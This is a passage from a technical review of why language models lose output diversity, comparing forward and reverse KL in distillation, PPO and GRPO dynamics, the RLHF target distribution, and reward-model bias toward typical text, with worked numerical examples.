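All three terms are averages over the training contexts. The rule comes from scaling all the student's logits by a common factor. At an optimum, a tiny change in that factor cannot change the loss, so the average logit must be the same whether the tokens come from the student or the teacher. Since log π is the logit minus a constant for each context, the average of −log π is also the same. That average is the student's entropy under the student's tokens, and the cross-entropy under the teacher's, which equals the teacher's entropy plus the forward KL. In the food example, the teacher's entropy is 0.69 nats, the forward KL is 0.69, and the student's entropy is 1.39.

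Reverse KL follows no such rule. It usually lowered the student's entropy below the teacher's, but raised it when there were too many contexts or when the teacher spread its probability widely. Whether reverse KL is mode-seeking therefore depends on the task.

SFT is also forward-KL training, so Zucchet and Linderman checked the rule on OLMo 2, a family of open models. After both pre-training and SFT, the models' average entropy closely matched their cross-entropy loss on the data they had last trained on. This is compatible with the overconfidence that Dang and colleagues found after repeated passes through mathematics data, because the rule applies to the training data, and a model can satisfy it there while being too confident about new problems. SFT can also lower a model's entropy without breaking the rule, as it did in OLMo 2 because the fine-tuning data had low entropy.

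### MiniLLM and reverse KL

Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023) argued in *MiniLLM* that small students should use reverse KL because it is better for them to produce a few kinds of answer correctly than to copy everything poorly. They used reinforcement learning to minimise KL(student || teacher) over whole answers, with each token's reward equal to the log of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's.

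This form of distillation had several of reinforcement learning's reliability problems. Gradients were noisy, small students found repetitive phrases that the teacher scored highly, and the summed reward favoured short or even empty answers. Gu and colleagues made three changes:

- They calculated the expected reward for the next token exactly, over the whole vocabulary.
- They drew tokens from a mixture of 80% student and 20% teacher.
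- They divided the reward for the rest of the answer by its length.

They tested each change with a GPT-2 student of about 125 million parameters and a teacher of 1.5 billion. The full method scored 24.6 on Rouge-L, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer. The score fell to 23.7 without the exact calculation, 20.4 without the teacher's tokens in the mixture and 14.7 without the length correction. Reverse KL still went down in these runs, so the training loss alone would not have shown the repeated or meaningless text.

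With these changes, MiniLLM beat the usual methods in almost all comparisons, with students from 120 million to 7 billion parameters. For example, Gu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA student from a 13-billion-parameter teacher on about 12,500 human-written instructions and answers. GPT-4 graded each model's answers against reference answers. The teacher scored 79.0 and the MiniLLM student 76.4. The student trained to match the teacher's token probabilities on fixed text scored 73.7, and the student trained with SFT on the teacher's text scored 73.6.

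Gu and colleagues' claim that MiniLLM loses little diversity is weaker. In the LLaMA answers, 99.0% of four-word sequences were distinct, compared with 99.5% after SFT without a teacher. This score measures how varied the wording is across the test set. They chose not to measure how much several answers to the same prompt differ, reasoning that many applications need only one correct answer. The results therefore don't show whether the student dropped some kinds of answer.

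### GKD and the student's own text

Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, treated the divergence and the source of the training text as separate settings. Their method, generalised knowledge distillation (GKD), can train on fixed text, student-written text or a mixture, with forward KL, reverse KL or a blend of the two. Its basic on-policy version uses forward KL. GKD also treats the student's answers as fixed and does not pass gradients back through sampling. This makes it closer to SFT than MiniLLM is, and Agarwal and colleagues argue that it is simpler and more stable.

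The teacher was a T5 model with about 3 billion parameters. The students had 77 million, 250 million and 800 million parameters, and all had already been through SFT. On-policy GKD's average gain over the starting student was 2.1 times that of the older distillation methods in summarisation, 1.7 times in translation and 1.9 times in arithmetic.

They also measured variety per prompt by training the smallest student on-policy with different divergences and comparing the summaries using Self-BLEU, which measures word overlap between a model's own outputs. Variety fell steadily from forward KL through the blends to reverse KL. Quality often improved in the same direction when they sampled at temperature 1, but the gap narrowed at lower temperatures. In a separate comparison with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, the divergence made little difference to quality. Gu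 and colleagues evaluated MiniLLM at temperature 1, where a forward-KL student's stray probability hurts quality most, so a lower temperature might have removed some of MiniLLM's advantage.

No KL direction was best on every task. Reverse KL did much better than forward KL on general instruction following, while forward KL did well on arithmetic.

### Does the direction matter after long training?

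Wu and colleagues argued in 2024, in *Rethinking Kullback–Leibler Divergence in Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, that the labels "mode-seeking" and "mode-covering" do not carry over to language models. They say that both directions of the KL divergence have the same optimum, and that a student trained for long enough reaches it with either. *SelecTKD* (2025) proves that, for a student that can adjust each token's probability freely, the gradient of either loss vanishes only when the student equals the teacher. Zucchet and Linderman add that the two losses also have almost the same gradient near this point. GX-Chen and colleagues make the same argument about reinforcement learning.

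*Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) points out that Wu's argument requires a student with enough capacity and an optimiser that reaches the global optimum, and that both are rare when a much smaller model learns from a large one. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), a student with 546 million parameters learned from a teacher with 1.82 billion. Its cross-entropy on real text was 2.42 nats with forward KL and 2.70 with reverse KL, which means that the reverse-KL student gave the actual next token about a quarter less probability, as a geometric mean. Cross-entropy is a forward-KL measure, so the comparison favours forward KL and cannot show which student wrote better text, but it does show that the two students learned different distributions. Wu's argument about the global optimum is sound, but a small student may never reach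 that optimum.

### On-policy distillation since 2025

In October 2025, Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, published the post "On-Policy Distillation", which uses reverse KL in a form that fits existing reinforcement-learning software. According to *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Jin, Min and colleagues, 2026), each token's reward is the same log ratio as in MiniLLM. The paper credits the post and work by the Qwen team with showing that on-policy distillation can match reinforcement learning on mathematics with a tenth of the compute.

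Jin and colleagues distilled Qwen3-8B into Qwen3-1.7B-Base and counted the positions where each model's next-token entropy was at least 1 nat, equivalent to about 2.7 equally likely tokens. A solution could often take several routes at these positions. On competition mathematics problems, they made up 18.5% of the teacher's tokens but only 6.8% of the student's.

Their remedy keeps the reverse-KL reward everywhere and adds forward KL where the teacher's entropy exceeds 0.8 nats, about 15–20% of tokens. The forward term covers only the teacher's 16 most probable tokens, so the student does not have to copy its long tail of unlikely ones. For a 4-billion-parameter student, these are the mean scores over six mathematics benchmarks, with eight answers per problem:

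| Training method | Average accuracy (%) | pass@8 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Matching probabilities on the teacher's text, forward KL | 36.6 | 58.0 |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | 41.8 | 56.5 |
| On-policy distillation, reverse KL | 41.5 | 56.7 |
| On-policy distillation, reverse KL plus some forward KL | 43.3 | 61.8 |

On-policy distillation with reverse KL produced almost the same pattern of results as reinforcement learning. Both were about five points more accurate than distillation with forward KL on the teacher's text, but slightly less likely to solve a problem at least once in eight attempts (pass@8). The extra forward-KL term improved both accuracy and pass@8. The gain in pass@8 was smaller for smaller students, at 2.4 points for 1.7 billion parameters and 1.4 for 0.6 billion. Some benchmarks are also very small. The rise from 26.7% to 36.7% on the 2024 AIME, a school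 mathematics competition with 30 problems, amounts to three more problems solved.

Higher entropy alone did not produce the same gain. Adding an entropy bonus to on-policy distillation kept the 1.7-billion-parameter student's entropy about as high, but its probabilities were further from the teacher's at uncertain positions, and its accuracy was lower on all four benchmarks in the comparison. The student needs to spread its probability over the tokens to which the teacher assigns substantial probability.

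Jin and colleagues also argue that reverse KL gives an unstable signal when the teacher is uncertain. In a toy problem with 80 tokens, the student's most probable token changed 84 times with a high-entropy teacher and 7 times with a low-entropy one. Some of this difference is unsurprising, since small updates easily reorder tokens with nearly equal probabilities. The student could also use only its ten most probable tokens, so it could not have matched the teacher anyway.

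Jin and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to reverse KL, but their main comparison also changes which model generates the training text. Zucchet and Linderman separated the two factors by distilling larger Qwen3 models into Qwen3-0.6B-Base with each combination of KL direction and text source. Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, whichever model generated the text. Training on the student's own text gave slightly higher entropy than training on the teacher's, but this effect was two to three times smaller than the effect of KL direction. They ran each combination only once, but the pattern held with all three teachers. Training a model on its own outputs therefore does not necessarily reduce its variety, which matters for explaining what happens in RLHF, where the model also trains on its own outputs.

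### Copying a narrow teacher

A student that matches a narrow teacher perfectly is also narrow, and the developer's sampling method can narrow the target further. Suppose a teacher gives four good answers 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares these probabilities and rescales them, so the answers make up 53%, 30%, 13% and 3% of the training data. If the student learns this distribution and becomes the next teacher at the same temperature, the shares become about 72%, 23%, 5% and 0.3%. The rarest answer almost disappears after two rounds, even though each student copies its data perfectly.

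The effect of filtering compounds in the same way. If a quality filter keeps the rarest answer half as often as the most common one, the ratio of the rarest to the most common halves in every round. This may be good if the rare answer is worse, but the same thing happens if the filter only penalizes its style.

Repeated distillation is enough to remove rare answers, even at temperature 1 and with no filter. An answer with a probability of one in a thousand has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of a thousand. If it is absent and the next model learns only from that sample, nothing in the data can bring it back. For a student that simply records how often each answer appeared, the expected chance that two of its answers differ is multiplied by 1 − 1/n each round, where n is the number of samples. For the four answers above, that chance starts at 70%. After ten rounds, it falls to 24%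 with ten samples per round, but only to 69% with a thousand.

Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, called the damage from such repeated training "model collapse" and found that rare content disappears first. Model collapse happens across generations of models and depends on each one learning mainly from the previous one's output, whereas mode collapse usually refers to a single model. If original human data is added to each round, later models can relearn lost answers.

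Self-distillation can create the same loop within a single training run. The teacher is a copy of the student with extra information in its prompt, such as feedback on how to solve the task. That information makes the teacher more certain, the student copies its certainty, and the next teacher starts out narrower. When Zucchet and Linderman tried this with Olmo 3 7B Instruct on chemistry questions, entropy collapsed under reverse KL. It also collapsed under a blend of forward and reverse KL if the teacher was updated with the student at every step. Using a slow-moving average of the student's weights as the teacher prevented this. The literature can be misleading about which loss works here, since Zucchet and Linderman found one self-distillation paper that reports using reverse KL but uses forward KL in its code.

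### Should alignment come before distillation?

To save compute, developers often distil a large model into a small one and then apply RLHF or DPO to the small one. Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, recommend the opposite order. Distillation can drop rare behaviours, and the distilled model then becomes the reference model for preference training. The policy hardly ever produces the dropped behaviours, so the reward can rarely reinforce the desirable ones.

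The KL penalty makes recovery even harder. Suppose the reference model gives a good answer a probability of one in a million, and the policy gives it a probability of 50%. With β = 0.7, the value in Cha and Cho's language-model experiments, the penalty each time the policy produces this answer is 0.7 × log(500,000), or about 9.2. That is more than the highest possible reward in those experiments, which was about 8.5.

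They make a similar argument about DPO, saying that the gradient vanishes for a preferred answer that is very unlikely under the reference model. But the policy equals the reference model when training starts, so every preference pair gets the same initial weight, however rare its preferred answer. The gradient fades once the answer has become sufficiently more likely than it was under the reference model. This can happen while the answer is still rare, so DPO is more likely to stop raising its probability too early than to fail to start.

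In Cha and Cho's first test, the outputs are points on a plane, and the true distribution has eight equal clusters. A model with six clusters learned from samples of this distribution, and a smaller model with three or four clusters then learned from the six-cluster model. The reward favoured points near one chosen cluster. Across 20 random seeds, aligning the six-cluster model and then distilling it nearly always earned a higher reward and placed points more accurately on the chosen cluster than distilling first and then aligning. The results also varied less between seeds in most of the experiments, and this held for both PPO and DPO. More training did not make up for distilling first.

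The language experiments used SmolLM2, a family of small open models. The 1.7-billion-parameter model stood in for the true distribution and generated text to train the 360-million-parameter model, which was then distilled into the 135-million-parameter model. Aligning the 360-million-parameter model before distilling it gave a final model with higher reward and a closer match to the target than distilling first, with both PPO and DPO. The align-first model also covered more of the original distribution with PPO, but slightly less with DPO.

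This is weaker evidence about rare behaviours than the test with clusters. The reward came from another small model, which Cha and Cho distilled at a temperature of 0.8, so it favoured text that was already probable. The two orders also align models of different sizes, so greater capacity may explain some of the advantage. Every text began from the prompt "The", and each result is an average over three seeds. Cha and Cho list the small models, the artificial reward and the simple prompt as limitations.

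Aligning first did not prevent mode collapse during alignment. Past a certain point in training, models trained with either PPO or DPO began repeating a few nearly identical, high-reward sentences, so Cha and Cho used earlier checkpoints for the comparison.

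## PPO with a KL penalty: why probability gathers on a few answers

Unlike the data in SFT or the teacher in distillation, a reward does not specify how common each good answer should be. How the policy divides its probability among several good answers depends on the update rule, the reference model and the strength of the KL penalty, β.

### One step on four answers

Without the KL penalty, the objective is the average reward, Σ π_i r_i. Its gradient on the logit of answer i is

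gradient on logit i = π_i (r_i − average reward)

The difference in the brackets is the advantage, which is positive for answers that score above the policy's current average. The factor π_i appears because the policy learns from its own outputs, and it produces answer i with probability π_i.

Suppose the policy again gives four answers 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, and the first three are equally good. The average reward is 0.9, and one step with a learning rate of 1 does this:

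| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Policy before | 0.700 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Change in logit | +0.07 | +0.01 | +0.01 | −0.09 |
| Policy after | 0.719 | 0.097 | 0.097 | 0.088 |

A, B and C have the same advantage, and A's logit rises seven times as much because A is seven times as common. B and C lose probability even though they receive the maximum reward. SFT doesn't have this problem, because its gradient, π_i − p_i, isn't multiplied by π_i.

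Rewards of 0, 0, 0 and −1 would give the same gradient, since adding a constant to every reward leaves the advantages unchanged. A can therefore gain probability simply because training pushes D down. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes the same effect in DPO, where the probability taken from a rejected answer goes disproportionately to the answers the policy already produces most often.

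### PPO's clipped update

The simplest policy-gradient algorithm, REINFORCE, uses each sampled answer for one update. PPO uses it for several, during which the policy moves away from the version that wrote the answer. Let ρ be the new probability of a sampled token divided by its old probability, and let a be its advantage. PPO maximises the average of

min( ρ·a, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·a )

where "clip" replaces ρ with the nearest value in the range, and ε is often 0.2. For a token with a positive advantage, the expression stops growing once ρ reaches 1.2, so the gradient from that token vanishes. For a token with a negative advantage, the gradient vanishes once ρ falls to 0.8. Other tokens can still push the probability further, so the clip is not a hard limit.

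On the first update after sampling, ρ is 1 everywhere and the clip has no effect, so PPO starts with the ordinary policy gradient. After that, the clip limits relative changes. If each answer were a single token, A could rise from 70% to 84%, B from 10% to 12%, and a one-in-a-million answer to 1.2 in a million before their gradients vanished. Clipping slows the concentration of probability but does not even out the probabilities of equally good answers.

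PPO usually estimates the advantage with a critic, a second network that predicts the reward. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular variant, has no critic. It samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average.

### Answers missing from the sample

The gradient above averages over all possible answers, but a real run estimates it from a sample. When the policy samples answer k, with advantage a, the logit of k changes in proportion to a(1 − π_k), and the logit of every other answer i changes in proportion to −a·π_i. An unsampled answer therefore gets no direct support, and its logit falls if the sampled answers did well. In a group of eight samples from the policy above, B is missing 43% of the time. A network's shared weights can reduce this effect, since reinforcing one answer may also raise the logits of similar ones.

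Sampling noise can also break a tie. Suppose two answers each have a probability of 50% and a reward of 1, but the critic predicts 0.9. Whichever answer the policy samples gets an advantage of 0.1 and becomes more likely. These updates cancel on average, but in any single run the probabilities drift. The drift slows as one answer becomes dominant, with a variance per step about 25 times smaller at 99% than at 50%, so a run that reaches 99% tends to stay there for a long time. Another random seed might end up with the other answer. Under GRPO, a group in which every answer scores 1 produces no update, so this drift occurs only when rewards within a group differ.

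### Reward without a penalty

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that collapse follows from maximising average reward and would happen even with perfect exploration and no sampling noise. They show that

rate of change of log(π_i / π_j) = π_i a_i − π_j a_j

where a_i and a_j are the advantages. If two answers are equally good and better than average, the more common one keeps pulling ahead.

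They describe the growth as exponential, which overstates the speed, because the average reward approaches 1 as D disappears and the advantages of A, B and C approach zero. For equally rewarded answers, exp(−z_i) − exp(−z_j) stays constant under infinitely small steps, so we can calculate the later probabilities. When D has fallen to 1%, A has about 90% and B and C have 4.4% each. When D has fallen to 0.1%, which takes about ten times as long, A has 97%. Removing D without changing the other proportions would have given A only 78%. Complete collapse is the limit, but a run of ordinary length may stop well short of it.

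Sinha and colleagues also say that the equation holds regardless of the KL penalty or entropy bonus. But their derivation includes neither, and a KL penalty pulls the probabilities of equally good answers back towards their proportions in the reference model.

The proposed remedy divides each reward by the current probability of the outcome, which cancels the factor π_i. The gradient becomes r_i − π_i Σ r_k, so in the example the logits change by −1.1, +0.7, +0.7 and −0.3, and training converges to a probability of one third each for A, B and C. This gradient equals the total reward times the SFT update on imaginary data in which each answer appears in proportion to its reward, so the remedy in effect turns reinforcement learning back into imitation. A weakness of this target is that a thousand poor answers with a reward of 0.01 each would together get ten times the probability of one excellent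 answer with a reward of 1.

In practice, Sinha and colleagues estimate each outcome's probability from how often it appears in a GRPO group. They trained Gemma 3 4B Instruct on HypoSpace, a benchmark whose problems each have a known set of correct answers, and measured what share of that set the trained model could produce:

| Type of problem | GRPO | GRPO with inverse-probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
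| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| 3D block structures | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Boolean expressions | 9.5% | 60.7% |

The gains are large, but the comparison has no figure for the model before training, so it can't show how much variety GRPO removed. The causal-graph result depends heavily on the settings. The 43.9% is the best of 15 combinations of group size and scaling cap, and groups of four gave only 17.6%.

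A smaller experiment shows why outcomes can start out unequal. In a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, 35 paths led to one and 7 to the other. The policy trained with GRPO reached both early in training, but later went almost entirely to the one with more paths. With scaling, the policy kept visiting both, though it still settled on a few paths to each. Similarly, an idea that can be worded in many ways starts out more probable in a language model.

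The method works only when outcomes repeat within a group. If all 16 essays in a group are different, each has an estimated frequency of 1/16, so the scaling multiplies every reward by the same number and GRPO's normalisation cancels it. Sinha and colleagues also note that the method does not directly apply to PPO with a learned critic. Their results on drug-like molecules are harder to interpret because the baseline, an established reinforcement-learning method called REINVENT, did so poorly. On a task called ALL-AMIDE, it failed to find 100 good molecules within 5,000 reward evaluations. In experiments by GX-Chen and colleagues on a task with the same name and threshold, REINVENT needed about 1,400.

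### The distribution that RLHF aims at

With the KL penalty included, the objective has a single optimum. Write ref for the reference model's probability of an answer. Then the objective is

Σ π r − β Σ π log(π / ref) = −β Σ π log( π / (ref · exp(r/β)) )

The expression ref · exp(r/β) is not yet a distribution, because it does not sum to one. Dividing it by its sum, Z, gives the target distribution:

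target = ref · exp(r/β) / Z

Substituting this into the objective gives

objective = β log Z − β KL(policy || target)

Z does not depend on the policy, so maximising the objective is the same as minimising the reverse KL to the target. The objective is highest when the policy equals the target.

For example, suppose the reference model assigns probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% to four answers, A, B, C and D. All four are good, but the reward model scores B 0.1 higher than the others. The last column gives the effective number of answers, which is one divided by the collision probability.

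| | A | B | C | D | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 3.3 |
| Target, β = 1 | 38.8% | 32.1% | 19.4% | 9.7% | 3.3 |
| Target, β = 0.1 | 26.4% | 53.8% | 13.2% | 6.6% | 2.6 |
| Target, β = 0.02 | 0.9% | 98.5% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 1.0 |

At β = 0.02, the policy that maximises the objective gives the same answer almost every time. A better optimiser or more data would only bring the trained policy closer to that optimum.

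This is the central argument of GX-Chen and colleagues, who hold that collapse comes mainly from the target distribution and not from the direction of KL. For any two answers,

log(target_1 / target_2) = log(ref_1 / ref_2) + (r_1 − r_2) / β

so a linear difference in reward becomes an exponential difference in probability. At β = 0.001, a value they describe as common, a reward difference of 0.1 makes one answer about 10⁴³ times as likely as another that was equally probable in the reference model. A learned reward model hardly ever gives two answers exactly the same score, so small and possibly meaningless differences can decide which answer survives.

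The formula also gives the β at which two answers become equally likely. In the example, A stays more common than B until β falls below 0.1 / log(4/3), or about 0.35. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this in a simulation with two peaks, where the less probable peak had the higher reward. The formula predicted that the policy would switch to the higher-reward peak at β = 0.132, and the trained policy switched between 0.15 and 0.10.

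### When good answers get equal rewards

An automatic check gives every correct answer the same reward, so the reward term in the formula cancels for any two correct answers. The ratio of their probabilities is then the same in the target as in the reference model, whatever the value of β. If A, B and C in the example are correct and D is wrong, lowering β moves the target towards 44% for A, 33% for B, 22% for C and 0% for D. In another simulation, GX-Chen and colleagues started with one correct answer 15 times as common as another, and the ratio was still 15 after training.

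They count this as collapse by design, since the objective never makes a rare correct answer as likely as a common one. This criticism is weaker than the one about unequal rewards, because the target distribution has nearly the same variety among correct answers as the reference model.

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calls the limiting distribution the filtered model, meaning the reference model with its wrong answers removed. Average reward alone does not determine this distribution, because a policy scores 1 whether it always gives the same correct answer or produces a thousand different ones. A small KL penalty breaks the tie in favor of the filtered model, which is the closest to the reference of all the policies that are always correct.

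He also shows that β has no fixed meaning across models. If the reference model is correct a fraction c of the time, then the target is correct a fraction

c·exp(1/β) / (1 − c + c·exp(1/β))

of the time. To aim for 90%, β should be 0.23 for a model that starts at 10% and 0.45 for one that starts at 50%. Two experiments with the same β may therefore have very different targets, which makes it hard to compare their losses of variety.

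### Changing the penalty

If the reverse KL were to blame, a natural remedy would be to penalise KL(reference || policy) instead. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the optimum for this forward-KL penalty:

target = β · ref / (Λ − r)

where Λ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. In the four-answer example, B's share is 32% at β = 1, 55% at 0.1 and 87% at 0.02, compared with 32%, 54% and 98.5% under the usual penalty. The strength of the penalty matters more than its direction here, but direction still has some effect at small β. At β = 0.001, the three slightly lower-scoring answers keep about 0.7% between them, whereas the usual penalty leaves them essentially nothing.

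Adding a forward-KL penalty does not turn the whole objective into forward-KL training, because the reward term is still an average over the policy's own answers. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that, except in trivial cases, the gradient of the combined objective is not the gradient of the forward KL to any fixed distribution. Forward-KL training towards the RLHF target would mean doing SFT on samples from that target, and nobody can sample from it directly. GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that sampling many answers, keeping the high-scoring ones and doing SFT on those approximates this training.

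Wang and colleagues (2023) applied the same idea to DPO in *Beyond Reverse KL*, partly because they expected the reverse KL to reduce diversity. Their version allows any f-divergence, a family of measures that average a convex function f of the ratio π/ref over the reference model. Reverse KL uses f(u) = u log u, and forward KL uses f(u) = −log u. At the optimum,

f′(π / ref) = (r − λ) / β

where f′ is the derivative of f and λ again makes the probabilities sum to one. Different choices of f change how strongly a reward difference affects the result, so this can soften the collapse in the table above. But for any strictly convex f, answers with equal rewards have equal ratios π/ref, so no choice of f makes a rare good answer more common relative to an equally rewarded common one.

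An entropy bonus can do that. With a bonus of strength η, the target is proportional to ref^(β/(β+η)) · exp(r/(β+η)), which flattens the reference model's preferences and weakens the effect of the reward. When β and η are both 0.1, B's share in the example falls from 54% to 39%, and D's rises from 7% to 14%. In a language model, the flattening also makes improbable nonsense more common, unless its reward is low enough to prevent this.

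### MARA: changing the reward

GX-Chen and colleagues propose to change the reward instead, with a method called mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA). A developer sets a threshold for a good answer. In each batch, MARA picks the good answer z to which the reference model gives the highest probability, and gives every good answer y the reward

r(z) + β ( log ref(z) − log ref(y) )

Answers below the threshold keep their original reward. For answers above it, the added term cancels the reference model's preference, so they all have the same probability in the new target. In the example with A, B and C above the threshold and β = 0.1, A is the anchor, B gets a bonus of 0.03 and C gets 0.07, and each has about a third of the target probability. Real differences in quality above the threshold no longer affect the target.

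They first tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Without MARA, all but one of the runs collapsed to a single number. With MARA, many runs produced the two numbers about equally often, and reward was as high. Most of the collapsed runs produced 1, which was already more likely under the original model, but the others must have produced 2. The target distribution can't explain those runs, because with equal rewards 1 stays more likely than 2 at every β. They look more like drift from sampling noise under a weak penalty.

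The second test trained Qwen3-1.7B on real user prompts with a learned reward model. RLOO, the baseline closest to MARA, compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers sampled for the same prompt.

| Measure | Before training | GRPO | RLOO | MARA, reverse-KL penalty | MARA, forward-KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward in training | 10.94 | 14.80 | 15.56 | 15.42 | 15.33 |
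| Test reward, different reward model | 1.17 | 1.32 | 1.28 | 1.45 | 1.60 |
| N-gram diversity | 0.413 | 0.497 | 0.514 | 0.543 | 0.568 |
| Embedding diversity | 0.220 | 0.193 | 0.192 | 0.186 | 0.193 |
| Functionally different answers | 4.01 | 3.96 | 3.88 | 4.14 | 4.62 |

These results modestly support MARA. The number of functionally different answers has a standard error of about 0.25, so only the forward-KL version is clearly ahead of RLOO. Ordinary reinforcement learning also barely changed that number in the first place. Embedding diversity fell under every method, including MARA.

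Adding MARA to REINVENT raised the number of high-reward molecules by 4–12% but made little difference to their structural diversity. One possible reason for such limited gains is that MARA equalises probability across individual outputs, not across kinds of output. If one idea has 400 acceptable wordings and another has four, giving every wording equal probability still favours the first idea by 100 to 1.

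### When the model cannot represent the target

The argument from the target distribution assumes that the policy can match it. Dymetman thinks language models usually can't match the filtered model, because to remove wrong answers, a model may have to base early choices in a text on what would be valid much later. Memorising one correct answer is much easier. With a small β, any gain in correctness outweighs staying close to the reference model, so he expects training to favour a few memorised answers over a policy that gives varied answers but is sometimes wrong.

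He illustrates this with sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, where a sequence is valid if its first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 sequences are valid, and the reference model produces a valid one 35% of the time. The policy has to choose the last token from the middle token alone, so it cannot remember how the sequence began. Dymetman trained it with exact gradients, which rules out sampling noise:

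| β | Most common sequences after training | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 000 at 37%, the rest spread over about 18 others | 2.52 |
| 0.2 | 000 at 63%, 111 at 20%, 222 at 14% | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 000 at 97% | 0.22 |
| 0.05 | 000 at 99.3% | 0.06 |

The filtered model has an entropy of about 2.0, so the policy ended up far narrower than its target. Minimising the forward KL from the filtered model keeps much more of the variety, but the resulting policy gives valid answers only 39% of the time, hardly better than the reference. The small student that mixed "ice cream" with "hot soup" had the same problem.

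The policy's limited memory explains only part of the collapse. A policy with this limit can spread its probability over three sequences, such as 000, 111 and 222, and still always produce a valid one. That policy is closer to the reference model than one that only produces 000, so it scores higher on the KL-penalised objective. The memory limit accounts for the fall from nine valid sequences to three, but the further fall to one must come from how gradient ascent updates the policy. Updates to a sequence shrink with its probability, so sequences that fall behind early recover very slowly.

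Dymetman also gave the policy enough memory to represent the target exactly, and it still collapsed at small β. Starting from a policy trained at a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse. He describes his argument about small β as a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee. A toy example with 27 sequences also can't show how large either effect is in a real language model. But he cites two studies of larger models, including one he co-wrote, in which objectives closer to forward KL preserved more diversity.

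### The direction of KL during training

Tajwar and colleagues also give the direction of KL a role when the policy can represent the target. They compare single gradient steps on the logits. Forward KL changes each logit in proportion to target_i − π_i, as in SFT. Reverse KL changes it in proportion to

π_i [ log(target_i / π_i) + KL(policy || target) ]

This is the KL-penalised policy gradient divided by β, so it again contains the factor π_i. Consider a policy that gives most of its probability to a bad answer, when the target favours two good answers equally:

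| | Common good answer | Rare good answer | Bad answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| Target | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Change in logit, forward KL | +0.25 | +0.40 | −0.65 |
| Change in logit, reverse KL | +0.41 | +0.17 | −0.58 |

The common good answer starts out four times as likely as the rare one. After one step with a learning rate of 1, it is 3.4 times as likely under forward KL and 5.1 times as likely under reverse KL. Both forward and reverse KL eventually reach the target, where the two answers are equally likely, but reverse KL first widens the gap.

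Tajwar and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because the policy can quickly concentrate probability on some of the high-reward answers. They prove that reverse KL moves probability faster than forward KL under certain conditions, including that neither of the answers compared has a probability too close to 1. In other cases, reverse KL can be slower. For example, if an answer has a probability of 0.1% and a target of 30%, and a single other answer has the rest, forward KL raises the first answer's logit about 50 times as much as reverse KL does in the first step.

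The experiments compared methods on small simulated problems, on tasks where the reward depended on the length of the answer, and on two preference datasets for chat models. Training on the policy's own samples and lowering the probability of bad answers helped most when the reference model rarely produced high-reward answers. When it already produced them often, SFT on preferred answers did about as well. The experiments measured reward, not variety, so they don't show how many good answers a model stops giving when trained with the faster methods.

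Their theory suggests that a policy trained with reverse KL can be narrower than its own target distribution if training stops before convergence. Developers often stop this early to avoid overfitting.

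## The reward model: taste for the typical, and overoptimization

With a small β, a reward difference of 0.1 can determine which of several good answers the model still produces after training. In RLHF, these differences come from a reward model trained on human comparisons. Some reflect quality, but others come from the annotators' taste for familiar text or from errors in the reward model.

### One answer at a time

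A reward model scores each answer independently of the other answers the policy might give to the same prompt. Somebody who asks for a joke every morning probably wants a different one each day, but no score r(x, y) can express that preference, because the preference is about the whole set of answers.

Average reward alone gives the policy no incentive to vary its answers. When several answers score equally well, the average is the same however the policy divides its probability among them. If one joke scores 1 and another 0.99, the policy with the highest average reward never produces the second. An incentive for variety has to come from a term that depends on the policy's own distribution, such as an entropy bonus.

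Requests for a random choice show the problem most clearly. If a user asks for a random number from 1 to 10, 7 is a good answer, and only many repeated requests reveal that the model always gives it. An annotator comparing one 7 with one 3 has no good reason to mark either down, so a slight average preference for 7 among annotators can be enough to make the model always choose it. Further rounds of feedback would probably correct this slowly, because if annotators start to mark down 7, the policy can switch to repeating another number.

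### One score for people who disagree

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which

P(people prefer answer 1 to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_1 − r_2)))

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer a summary in bullet points and 40% prefer prose. The fitted reward is then higher for bullet points by log(0.6 / 0.4), about 0.41. If the reference model produces both formats equally often, the target distribution gives bullet points 60% at β = 1, which matches the annotators, but 98% at β = 0.1.

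The fitted difference is also the same whether every annotator has only a weak preference or two groups have firm, opposite preferences. In the second case, a policy that always uses bullet points disappoints the same 40% of people every time. Chakraborty and colleagues argued in 2024 that a single reward model is inadequate for such diverse preferences.

### Annotators prefer typical text

People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and argue that it causes mode collapse even when the reward model fits its data perfectly. They measured it in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rate each answer for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers, where both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt and were rated equally correct, and calculated how probable each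 answer was under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model to predict which answer the annotators rated more helpful.

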